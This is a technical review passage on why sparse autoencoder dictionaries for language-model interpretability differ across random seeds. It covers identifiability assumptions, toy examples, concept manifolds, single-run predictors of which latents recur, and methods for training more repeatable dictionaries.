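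The spark condition limits $k$ to at most $n/2$, because any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are dependent and the spark therefore can't exceed $n+1$. The Pythia-70M SAEs whose stable share fell to 3% had $k=256$ in 512 dimensions, which is at this limit. GPT-2 SAEs with $k=64$ in 768 dimensions are well below it, but they can still violate the condition. If three latents lie in the same plane, the spark drops to 3 and the guarantee holds only for $k=1$.

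*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related condition, low mutual coherence, which means that the largest absolute cosine between any two columns is small. A standard bound requires this value to be below $1/(2k-1)$, or 0.008 for $k=64$. No dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can meet that bound, because some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still be unique. According to the paper, it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries with unique codes.

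The paper also suggests that an SAE's nearly linear encoder isn't expressive enough to find the sparse code, which is hard to find even if the dictionary is known. The uniqueness theorems are about the best possible codes, which an SAE may be unable to compute.

### Four assumptions behind agreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when two SAEs should learn the same dictionary. They compare an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. Their distance between two decoders is the smallest difference that any reordering of the columns can achieve:

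$$d_D(\theta,\theta')=\min_{P}\lVert \bar D(\theta)-\bar D(\theta')P\rVert_F$$

Here $\bar D$ is the decoder with columns of length one and $P$ is a permutation. The distance is zero only if both dictionaries contain the same directions. This distance and the matching one for encoders go to zero in probability as $N$ grows if the theorem's four assumptions hold. The last column of the table applies these assumptions to two runs that differ only in their initial weights.

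| Assumption | What it requires | Two seeds on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Common objective | The same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights | Holds |
| Statistical consistency | The loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution, for all possible weights at once | Can't explain a difference, since both runs use the same sample |
| Optimisation consistency | Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample | May fail |
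| Identifiability | All the best solutions have the same features up to order, and clearly different ones have a clearly higher loss | May fail |

Seed dependence must mean that optimisation consistency, identifiability or both fail. When the runs are equally good, a failure of identifiability is the natural explanation, although runs stuck in different local minima with equal loss would look the same.

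The proof also shows that the two assumptions are hard to separate in practice. Let $a$ be the largest gap between the loss on the sample and the loss on the whole distribution, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. The trained SAE's loss on the whole distribution is then at most $2a+\eta$ above the minimum. Let $\Delta(\epsilon)$ be the smallest loss penalty for a dictionary that differs from the best one by at least $\epsilon$. The theorem forces a run to within $\epsilon$ of the best dictionary only when

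$$2a+\eta<\Delta(\epsilon)$$

Suppose a very different dictionary explains only 0.01 percentage points less variance than the best one, and training typically ends 0.1 points short of the best. A run could then end near either dictionary, even though the best one is unique. More training would distinguish them only if it closed most of the 0.1-point gap.

The unstable latents in real SAEs are probably close to this situation. When Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random latents, removing unstable ones barely changed the explained variance, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. If these latents have so little effect on the loss, the loss can only weakly constrain their directions.

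### An exact tie on a circle

Ties in reconstruction error between different dictionaries are easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE has three latents, with one active on each input. Each encoder row equals its decoder column. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each input activates the latent whose direction is nearest, and the squared error is the squared sine of the angle between the input and that direction. Run B's directions are run A's rotated by 60 degrees, so both runs have the same average error.

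| Input | Squared error in run A | Squared error in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50° | 0.587 | 0.030 |
| 110° | 0.030 | 0.587 |
| Average over the circle | 0.293 | 0.293 |

Both runs explain 70.7% of the variance. Run B's dictionary is run A's rotated by 60 degrees. The data look the same after any rotation, so every rotated copy of the dictionary gives the same loss. Three evenly spaced directions are the best arrangement for three latents here, so each rotation is a global minimum, and even a perfect optimiser would return a different one for each seed.

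Each direction in A has a cosine of 0.5 with two directions in B and −1 with the third. The highest cosine is 0.5, so neither nearest-neighbour nor Hungarian matching finds any matches at a cutoff of 0.7. PW-MCC takes absolute values, so it pairs each direction with its opposite and gives a perfect score of 1. Both dictionaries also span the same plane, so projecting B's directions onto the span of A's leaves them unchanged.

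The tie remains if all three latents can be active. For an input at angle $\theta$, latent $i$ with direction $\theta_i$ can have the activation

$$f_i=\tfrac23\big(1+\cos(\theta-\theta_i)\big)$$

The three directions sum to zero, so the constant parts cancel and the rest adds up to the input exactly. Both dictionaries now have no error. The uniqueness theorem applies in neither case, because with one active latent the spark of 3 is high enough but the reconstruction isn't exact, and with three the spark is too low.

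Runs A and B tie only because the activations are spread smoothly around the circle, which leaves the dictionary's angle undetermined. If all the activations were at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, run A would reconstruct them perfectly and run B would have an error of 0.75 on every one.

A mismatch also requires a small number of latents. With four or more evenly spaced directions in a plane, the nearest one in another run is never more than 45 degrees away, so every latent has a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Even with three, a random rotation leaves them matched about 76% of the time. An ambiguous plane therefore can't easily produce latents that reappear in fewer than 5% of runs. Such rare latents require more dimensions, and few enough latents that two runs rarely learn directions close together.

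### Subspaces that recur when latents don't

If something like the circle happens in language models, the unstable latents of different runs should span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They collected the decoder columns of one run's unstable latents into a matrix and calculated its effective rank from the singular values $\sigma_k$:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

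Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses, with weakly used ones counted only in part. Both dictionaries in the circle example have an effective rank of exactly 2. Among equal-sized sets of GPT-2 latents, effective rank was about 80% of the 768 dimensions for stable latents, 65% for unstable latents, and 59% for latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs.

They then took the top $r$ singular directions of the unstable set from run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable set in another run $s$ lies within them:

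$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r)=\frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}$$

$X^{(s)}$ is the matrix of unstable decoder columns in run $s$, and $P^{(a)}(r)$ projects onto the directions from run $a$. Directions from another run captured nearly as much of $X^{(s)}$ as run $s$'s own directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues got similar results with a logistic regression trained to predict from a latent's decoder column whether the latent was unstable. It performed about as well on another seed as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score was 0.73 when "unstable" meant that a latent never reappeared, and 0.67 when it meant that a latent reappeared in at most 10% of runs. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would give an F1 score of only about 0.18.

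So unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. But that region has 450 to 500 dimensions (59% to 65% of 768), far more than the two of a plane. If the circle mechanism is responsible, many small groups of latents, each with its own ambiguous subspace, probably fill the region together. Pooling about 1,600 unstable latents can't show whether these small groups also match across runs. Poorly trained latents could occupy a shared region too, because every run sees the same data and probably leaves similar reconstruction errors for its remaining latents to fit.

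Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer evidence in a synthetic dataset with known directions. They generated 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 in general positions and 20 in one plane, and made each activation by adding eight of them. TopK SAEs with $k=8$ recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the reappearance probability for the 20 in the plane was only about 0.25. The latents for these 20 still had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were more similar across seeds than random ones would be. Optimisation was evidently good enough to find the 80, so sharing a low-dimensional subspace is enough to make latents unstable.

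Another part of this experiment tested whether the true directions would have lowered the loss. On inputs where the SAE used exactly one unstable latent, Gerasimov and colleagues added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error to estimate the missing true direction. They clustered these estimates and replaced the unstable decoder columns with the cluster centres. The new columns were closer to the true directions, but freezing them and retraining the encoder did not improve the explained variance. This suggests that the true directions and the ones the SAE learned are about equally good for reconstruction, as you would expect if identifiability had failed.

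A simple rotation within the plane doesn't explain the figure of 0.25, however. In a plane, a cosine of 0.7 or more covers 91 of the 360 degrees, so one random direction matches a given latent about 25% of the time, and at least one of twenty matches it 99.7% of the time. The 20 latents therefore can't all have been spread around the plane in every run. A few latents are enough to cover a plane, so the others probably took on components from outside it. The experiment shows that training doesn't recover individual directions in a crowded subspace, but the cause may be more complicated than in the circle example.

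Gerasimov and colleagues present the subspace results as evidence for one mechanism, and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

### Concepts that lie on curves

The circle example would apply directly if a language model stored some concepts on curves or surfaces, also called manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does. In layer 19, activations for the days of the week form a cycle, and those for colours form a curved surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along it. Moving an activation along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

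An SAE can represent a manifold in different ways. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the whole group is active everywhere on it. In "shattering", each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and few are active together. "Dilution" is a mixture, with many overlapping latents and no compact group that represents the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why dictionaries vary between runs. A flat space has many equally good bases, and a curve can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, so runs with different initial weights may give different but equally valid decompositions.

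In one study, SAEs with 512 latents, trained on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, captured the manifolds best when $k$ was near 4, the number of manifolds in each synthetic activation. Larger values of $k$ led to dilution, in which an SAE uses many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The study also trained five types of SAE on Llama, and those that explained more than 85% of the variance were, on average, diluted too. Redundant latents give different runs more ways to reconstruct the same manifold, and dilution at high $k$ fits the finding that TopK SAEs agree less across seeds as $k$ grows.

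This account probably applies to some concepts more than others. Each latent on the days-of-the-week manifold specialised in a particular day. The days form seven natural clusters, so different seeds should tend to learn the same directions, as with the clustered data on the circle. Most of the SAEs represented years with latents for the decade and latents for the final digit, which are active every ten years. Another run should easily find both kinds. Temperature and colour have fewer natural breaks, so the choice of directions is more likely to be ambiguous.

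The main weakness is that their main experiments don't compare SAEs from different seeds. The argument shows that valid alternatives exist, but not that different runs learn them. Their methods could be adapted to check this. When they tried to group the top three latents of each of three manifolds, decoder cosine similarity failed, but measures based on which latents are active together worked. Someone could group the latents of two runs by co-activation, then test whether each group in one run spans the same small subspace as a group in the other. This would also show whether the unstable region that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 consists of small groups that match across seeds.

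### Other explanations

Alternatively, seed dependence may be a problem of optimisation rather than identifiability, with the TopK function making training erratic. Its output jumps when two latents swap places at the cutoff, and only the selected latents receive gradient from the main loss on that token. A latent with a slight initial advantage could be selected on more tokens, improve on them and keep its advantage, so small differences in the initial weights would decide which latents remain active.

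The fixed budget of $k$ active latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues blame, is a likelier main cause of TopK's instability than the jumps at its cutoff. JumpReLU also jumps at its threshold, and HierarchicalTopK has the same kind of cutoff as TopK, yet both were more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

A limit of $k$ active latents can leave the dictionary undetermined. Suppose some activations vary only in strength along one direction. One latent in that direction reconstructs them perfectly. So do two latents at 30 degrees on either side, each with an activation 0.577 times the strength, and so do two at 20 degrees with slightly smaller activations. If $k$ is large enough for both latents to be active, a TopK SAE has zero error in all these cases. An L1 penalty would favor the single latent, whose activation equals the strength, over the pair at 30 degrees, whose activations total 1.155 times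 the strength. This could help explain why ReLU-L1 SAEs are more stable and why TopK SAEs become less stable as $k$ grows.

It's unclear how often a real SAE has more active latents than it needs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most published SAEs have too few. If so, the shortage would force latents to mix features. An L1 penalty can't always favor one of two equally good dictionaries either. In the circle example, the penalty would be the same for both dictionaries, by symmetry.

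Brzozowski and Chung attribute the differences to the encoder and decoder being free to point in different directions. For each latent, they compute an alignment score, the inner product of its encoder row and decoder column. With a single latent and a single input, perfect reconstruction requires a score of 1. In trained SAEs, the latents form two clusters, one well aligned and one with scores near zero, where the encoder row and decoder column are almost perpendicular. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with the latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in a second dictionary, which means that latents with low scores are less likely to recur. Constraining every score to be 1 made dictionaries from different seeds more similar.

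This is good evidence that misalignment contributes to seed dependence, but misalignment is unlikely to be the only cause. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in similarity unexplained. The constraint also nearly eliminated dead latents, which should improve matching on its own. In the circle example with one active latent, every latent in both runs has an alignment score of 1, yet the dictionaries don't match. Brzozowski and Chung's claim that the loss has several equally good valleys is plausible, but better agreement under a constraint doesn't show that the valleys were equally good.

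Song and colleagues list feature splitting, absorption and the limits of the encoder as possible causes. Absorption is a weak candidate because it lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so every run should tend to show it. It could still produce mismatches if different runs absorbed different cases.

The results on training data are also evidence against absorption as an explanation for the differences between runs. In the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma, absorption got worse as more data brought the dictionaries closer to the 500-million-token reference. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, the 5-million-token SAEs scored 0.098 higher than the reference and the 50-million-token SAEs 0.030 higher. This doesn't rule absorption out, because the comparison changed the amount of data and not the seed, and the differences for BatchTopK were not statistically significant.

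### Why crowded latents recur

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run should have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region leaves room for rotation.

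Matched latents in crowded regions were active on the same tokens, which is evidence against the idea that they only matched nearby directions in a shared subspace. One possible explanation is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents, while isolated latents are accidents of initialisation.

This is evidence against one reading of the shared-subspace account, in which stable latents only appear to match. It is much weaker evidence about the unstable latents. Lim and colleagues applied the activation test to stable latents. The test can't show whether unstable latents are alternative directions in a shared subspace or accidents, because they have no close counterpart in the other runs.

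Latents can also share a subspace without being crowded. The three directions in run A of the circle example lie in one plane, but their cosines with one another are −0.5, so the crowding measure would treat them as far apart. Bhalla and colleagues similarly note that latents that together span a manifold's space may be nearly perpendicular. An ambiguous group can therefore consist entirely of isolated latents. Both findings could be true if stable latents cluster around well-represented concepts and unstable ones are spread thinly over subspaces that the data don't determine.

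### How much each cause contributes

The synthetic experiments show that non-unique directions are enough to make latents unstable, but not what share of the unstable latents in a language model arises this way. Incomplete training can't account for all of them, because the unstable share on GPT-2 levelled off as training continued. But the share would also level off if runs got stuck in poor local minima, so the plateau alone isn't evidence for ties over nonconvexity.

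Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE from latents that had recurred in many runs and continued training it. Some of the latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities, which you wouldn't expect if unstable directions were only failures of training. Gerasimov and colleagues take the drift as a sign that such directions can be useful for reconstruction.

A more direct test would keep the stable latents of run A, replace its unstable decoder columns with those of run B, freeze the decoder and retrain only the encoder. If the loss returned to its original value, the two sets of unstable latents would be interchangeable for reconstruction, and repeating the exchange with small groups of latents would show which groups are interchangeable. If the loss stayed higher, run B's unstable latents would depend on the rest of its dictionary, and the two runs would be in separate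 valleys of the loss landscape. Even if the sets were interchangeable, both runs could be equally far from the lowest possible loss.

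## How to tell from one dictionary which latents would recur

Computing a latent's reappearance probability requires other runs, but someone with only one dictionary can still make an informed guess. Latents that recur in almost every run differ on average from those that recur in almost none, and a single run is enough to measure many of the differences. Gerasimov and colleagues described these differences on GPT-2, and Lim and colleagues built a predictor that scores each latent from one run.

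### Frequency, tokens and explanations

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, stable latents were active on an average of 0.44% of held-out tokens, and unstable latents on 0.18%. Stable latents were also more likely to have very strong activations. Given the size of each group, these rates imply that about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and only about 3 are unstable, although unstable latents make up a tenth of the dictionary.

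Frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular latent would recur, though. Paulo and Belrose compared how often each latent was active with how many of eight other runs shared it. The most frequent latents recurred in all eight runs and the rarest in none, but a significant number of latents that no other run shared were active more often than some latents that every run shared.

The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the variety of tokens that activate a latent by their entropy,

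$$H_i=-\sum_v \pi_i(v)\log\pi_i(v)$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s activations that fall on token $v$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8\approx2.08$. Unstable latents tended to have less variety, but both groups included latents with low and high entropy. Low-entropy stable latents responded to a single word or a few synonyms, while unstable latents responded to things like punctuation and fragments of words. You therefore have to look at the tokens as well as the entropy.

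Automatic explanations show the same contrast. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, and kept the descriptions that predicted with more than 70% accuracy which passages activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent responded to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labelled descriptions to learn from, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

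The dictionary has many more stable latents than unstable ones, so these percentages are easy to misread. The keyword count covered 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones, so about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones had "substring" in their description. A latent from these two groups with that word in its description is therefore still more likely to be stable. "Phrase" is more useful, since about 98% of the latents with that word were stable. GPT-5's accuracy was measured on equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, so on a whole dictionary, more of the latents it labeled unstable would actually be stable.

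### What happens when the latents are removed

An unstable latent matters less if the SAE works about as well without it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by zeroing random latents. Unstable latents are active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. This more than made up for the difference in frequency, since removing 100 stable latents deletes about 0.44 activations per token and removing 400 unstable ones deletes about 0.72. However, the unstable activations also tend to be weaker.

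Explained variance barely changed when they removed unstable latents. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 at layer 7 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Again, removing many unstable latents did modest harm, less than removing far fewer stable ones. They repeated both tests after rescaling each damaged reconstruction to its original length, because deleting latents shrinks the vector, which could itself do harm. They drew ten random groups of latents at each size.

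This is good evidence that unstable latents contribute little as a group, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because the test averages over ordinary web text. The latent for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run would barely affect that average, but it could matter a lot to someone studying how the model handles legal text. Because the test leaves every other latent unchanged, it also can't show what a dictionary would lose if training had never produced any unstable latents. The other latents might then have compensated.

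### A predictor from a single run

Lim and colleagues combined six statistics into one prediction of whether a latent is stable, using labels from their three Pythia-70M runs. As before, stable latents had a match in both of the other runs, and unstable ones had a match in neither. They excluded latents that matched in only one. They also excluded latents active fewer than 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens, because some of the statistics would be unreliable for these.

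They then put the six statistics on a common scale. If $s_{ij}$ is statistic $j$ for latent $i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic, the standardised value is $z_{ij}=(s_{ij}-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$. A logistic regression turns the six values into a number between 0 and 1:

$$q_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_j w_j z_{ij}\big)}$$

Training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ so that stable latents get high values and unstable ones low values. Lim and colleagues trained on four fifths of the latents and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until they had tested every latent.

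They report accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Suppose three stable latents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unstable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The stable latent scores higher in five of the six stable–unstable pairs, so the AUROC is $5/6\approx0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

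With $k=64$ and 1 billion training tokens, the six statistics together had an AUROC of 0.869, against 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The table shows how well each statistic does alone and how much the combined AUROC falls when it is left out.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine between the latent's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
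| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in squared error when the latent is set to zero, on tokens where it was active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when active, on a log scale | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the latent is active, on a log scale | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | The constant added to the latent's score | 0.545 | 0.004 |

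Crowding is the strongest single predictor, and more crowded latents are more likely to recur. Computing it requires only the decoder, so a user without access to activations could rank latents nearly as well as one who also knew how often each was active. Adding frequency to crowding raises the AUROC only from 0.816 to 0.818.

Reconstruction contribution does well alone but is almost worthless next to the others, and a little algebra suggests why. Let $r$ be the reconstruction error on a token and let a latent with activation $f$ have a decoder column $d$ of length one. Setting the latent to zero raises the squared error by

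$$\lVert r+f d\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2=f^2+2f\,\langle r,d\rangle$$

If the remaining error has little component along $d$, the increase is about $f^2$. A latent's reconstruction contribution is then roughly its average squared activation, which adds little information beyond its mean activation.

Lim and colleagues also used their rotated dictionaries to check that crowding predicts real matches. Crowding predicted which latents came closest to a match in a rotated dictionary no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. When they also required matched latents to have correlated activations, the full predictor scored 0.872, almost the same as before. On a fresh set of five runs, crowding had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.812 when they used only three of those runs to label the latents, as expected if more runs make the labels less noisy.

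### Where the predictor fails

A predictor is useful to someone who has one dictionary only if it works on dictionaries it wasn't fitted on. The predictor transferred almost perfectly to another seed and well to larger models in the same family. When fitted on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-410M, it scored 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a predictor fitted on Pythia-410M's own labels.

On GPT-2 Small the regression scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing and means that unstable latents tended to rank above stable ones. The scaling caused this. Reconstruction contribution varied 142 times as much across latents in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so it outweighed the other five statistics when Lim and colleagues standardised it with Pythia's mean and standard deviation. Its weight was probably negative, which can happen when a regression contains two statistics that carry nearly the same information.

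Recomputing the means and standard deviations on GPT-2 raised the AUROC to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2's own labels. This correction needs GPT-2's statistics but no extra seeds, so anyone with the dictionary and some activations could make it. Lim and colleagues suspect that part of the scale difference comes from the first token of each passage, whose activation vector in GPT-2 is 34 times as long as the median, but they haven't tested removing it.

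Frequency alone scored 0.494 on GPT-2 Small, so it was useless there, even though another study found that stable GPT-2 latents are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Both results can hold if a minority of very frequent latents raises the stable average, or if many unstable latents were too rare to meet the minimum of 100 activations. The studies also used neighbouring layers and different training text, which may also contribute to the difference. In any case, sorting latents by frequency is not a reliable way to find the unstable ones.

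Predictors also transfer poorly between training lengths. A predictor fitted on SAEs trained for 50 million tokens scored 0.937 on those SAEs but 0.697 on SAEs trained for 1 billion, and recomputing the scaling lowered this to 0.630. Only 15% of the labelled latents were stable after the short run, compared with 76% after the long one, so predictors fitted on the two sets of SAEs learned to separate quite different populations. Anyone applying a published predictor to a released dictionary therefore needs to know how long the dictionary was trained.

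The predictor was also worse at high $k$, with an AUROC of 0.708 at $k=256$. Lim and colleagues have tested it only on TopK SAEs, at one layer per model. It may not work on JumpReLU dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope, where the encoder bias and activation strengths work differently.

### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung's alignment score, the inner product of a latent's encoder row and decoder column, takes even less compute, since it needs no text and only one multiplication per activation dimension. Lengthening the encoder row and shortening the decoder column by the same factor doesn't change what the SAE computes, and it doesn't change the score either. Brzozowski and Chung found the cluster of latents with scores near zero in published SAEs on Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

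The alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with the best match in a second dictionary, which suggests that it predicts recurrence. However, the second dictionary was larger than the first, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new run with the effect of a new width. The result also comes only from ReLU SAEs on one layer of a Pythia model. Nobody has published a correlation between the alignment score and a reappearance probability measured over many seeds.

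A low score is better evidence than a high one, because the larger dictionary consistently lacked latents that scored near zero. A high score may only reflect how the latent was initialized. Many recipes start with each encoder row equal to its decoder column. If both have length one, every latent scores 1 before training, and a latent that training barely changed would still score high.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) counted a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder column exceeded 0.1. All 16,384 latents passed in their standard TopK SAE on Pythia-70M with $k=40$. Yet fewer than 2% of latents were shared between seeds under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, and fewer than 10% had a decoder match above 0.7. This is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found at the same layer with a smaller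 dictionary, so Jedryszek and Crook's training may have been short or unusual in some other way. But a user who had only the weights could not have detected the low overlap with this check.

In any public collection that covers adjacent layers, you could also check whether a latent has a close decoder match in the next layer's SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have such a match. In Gemma Scope, though, the shared seed could create matches between layers that have nothing to do with stability.

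### Why a good explanation is not evidence of recurrence

A clear explanation that predicts where a latent is active doesn't necessarily mean that the latent represents something real in the model, which another run would also find. Most people who browse a released dictionary nonetheless judge a latent by its explanation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the first half of this inference. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of the same models. The first version had the original weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at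 the input. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, explanations for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider on small models, where the random ones scored lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

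A random network can give interpretable latents because the same token always enters it as the same vector. Random weights scramble that vector consistently, so an SAE can learn to detect the result. One latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to the token "papers" in text about abrasive papers, essays and vehicle documents. Its explanation described it as a word for written documents, which is reasonable even though the latent does not represent that meaning.

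Heap and colleagues also measured token entropy, which stayed low in the random models but rose in later layers of the trained model, as latents came to respond to ideas that many different words can express. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a high explanation score, so a clear explanation that covers many different words is better evidence of something the model learned than one that covers a single token. They claim only that the average explanation score doesn't show the difference between SAEs on trained and random models, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

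They didn't test whether the random models' latents recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2, hardly any did, despite high explanation scores. One possible reason simple token detectors don't recur is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries have 16,384 latents, so each run could settle on a different selection or mixture of tokens.

Within one trained model, explanation scores carry some information about which latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a perfect score was 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. But scores above 0.7 were common in both groups. If the group sizes from their comparison of SAE types apply, about 64% of unstable latents and 77% of stable ones scored that high.

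Explanation scores are even less useful for comparing whole dictionaries. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the weights, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, while the distribution of explanation scores hardly changed. The score comparison covers only latents that got a valid explanation, which was all 300 sampled without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. Still, a user comparing average explanation scores would have had no reason to prefer the far more repeatable dictionary.

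### What a prediction lets a user claim

With a predictor like the one from Lim and colleagues, a user can rank the latents of a TopK dictionary by how likely they are to have a close decoder match in a run with new initial weights but the same data and settings. The ranking may not hold for a different width, training corpus or even data order, because none of those changed between the runs that provided the labels.

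The predictor is better for choosing latents to rely on than for choosing latents to throw away. Its AUROC on GPT-2 was 0.772. If the scores of stable and unstable latents each follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cutoff that half of the stable latents pass would also let through about 15% of the unstable ones. Since about 72% of the labelled latents were stable, about 90% of those above the cutoff would be stable. A cutoff that caught half of the unstable latents would also catch about 15% of the stable ones, so only about 57% of the latents it flagged would be unstable.

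These figures also overstate the predictor's performance, because about a fifth of the GPT-2 latents had no label. Most of these had matched in one of the two other runs but not both. A user's dictionary will also contain such latents, unmarked, and the predictor will score them too.

$q_i$ also shouldn't be read as the probability that a latent will recur, because Lim and colleagues gave the stable and unstable groups equal total weight in training, although the stable group was larger. In a dictionary where 76% of labelled latents are stable, a latent with $q_i = 0.5$ has about a 76% chance of recurring, assuming the predictor is otherwise well calibrated. To convert $q_i$ to a probability, users would need to know the stable share of their own dictionary, which they can't measure from one run.

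Lim and colleagues argue that researchers need to collect labels only once, because the predictor then carries over to new models. But fitting and testing the predictor took 23 SAEs, including three on GPT-2 Small. Without those three, researchers would not have known that the original scaling ranked GPT-2's latents worse than chance, or that the rescaled version worked.

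## How to train dictionaries that agree across seeds

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make agreement between runs a goal of SAE training and report it alongside reconstruction error. A team that has explained thousands of latents can reuse the explanations after retraining only if the new dictionary contains the same latents. If a company publishes a dictionary but keeps its training data private, outsiders have more reason to trust a latent that appears in several runs. Much existing work also assumes agreement without checking it. Researchers who steer a model, for example, add a latent's direction to its activations to change what it writes, and they assume that the latent is well defined.

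Another proposal is to use agreement across seeds to choose settings. A TopK SAE reconstructs better as $k$ grows, so you can't tell from reconstruction error when $k$ is too large. On synthetic data, PW-MCC, which measures agreement between dictionaries, fell when $k$ was either too small or too large.

Two runs can agree and both be wrong. If you start two runs from the same dictionary and stop them after one step, their PW-MCC will be almost exactly 1, whatever the dictionary contains. Even without this trick, agreement can rise while the dictionaries get no closer to the truth. In one test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data built from 800 true directions, which they grouped into between 1 and 100 clusters. As the number of clusters increased, PW-MCC rose steadily from 0.621 to 0.665, but the match to the true directions stayed at about 0.74.

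Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separate two ideas that the literature tends to merge. Two runs are stable if they agree at the end of training, and they stabilise if they start apart and converge. Only convergence is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because runs that agree at the end may simply have started out alike. Evaluating a method that claims to make SAEs more repeatable therefore requires knowing what the runs had in common before training began. Even convergence doesn't guarantee correct latents, since every run may mix features in the same way when L0 is too low.

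### Archetypal SAEs and a shared starting point

Archetypal SAEs restrict the directions that a dictionary can contain. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced them for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. The method first runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts the activations into clusters and returns the average of each cluster. Every decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these cluster centres, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. If each row of $C$ is a centre and each row of $W$ holds one latent's weights, the dictionary, with one latent per row, is

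$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert\le\delta$$

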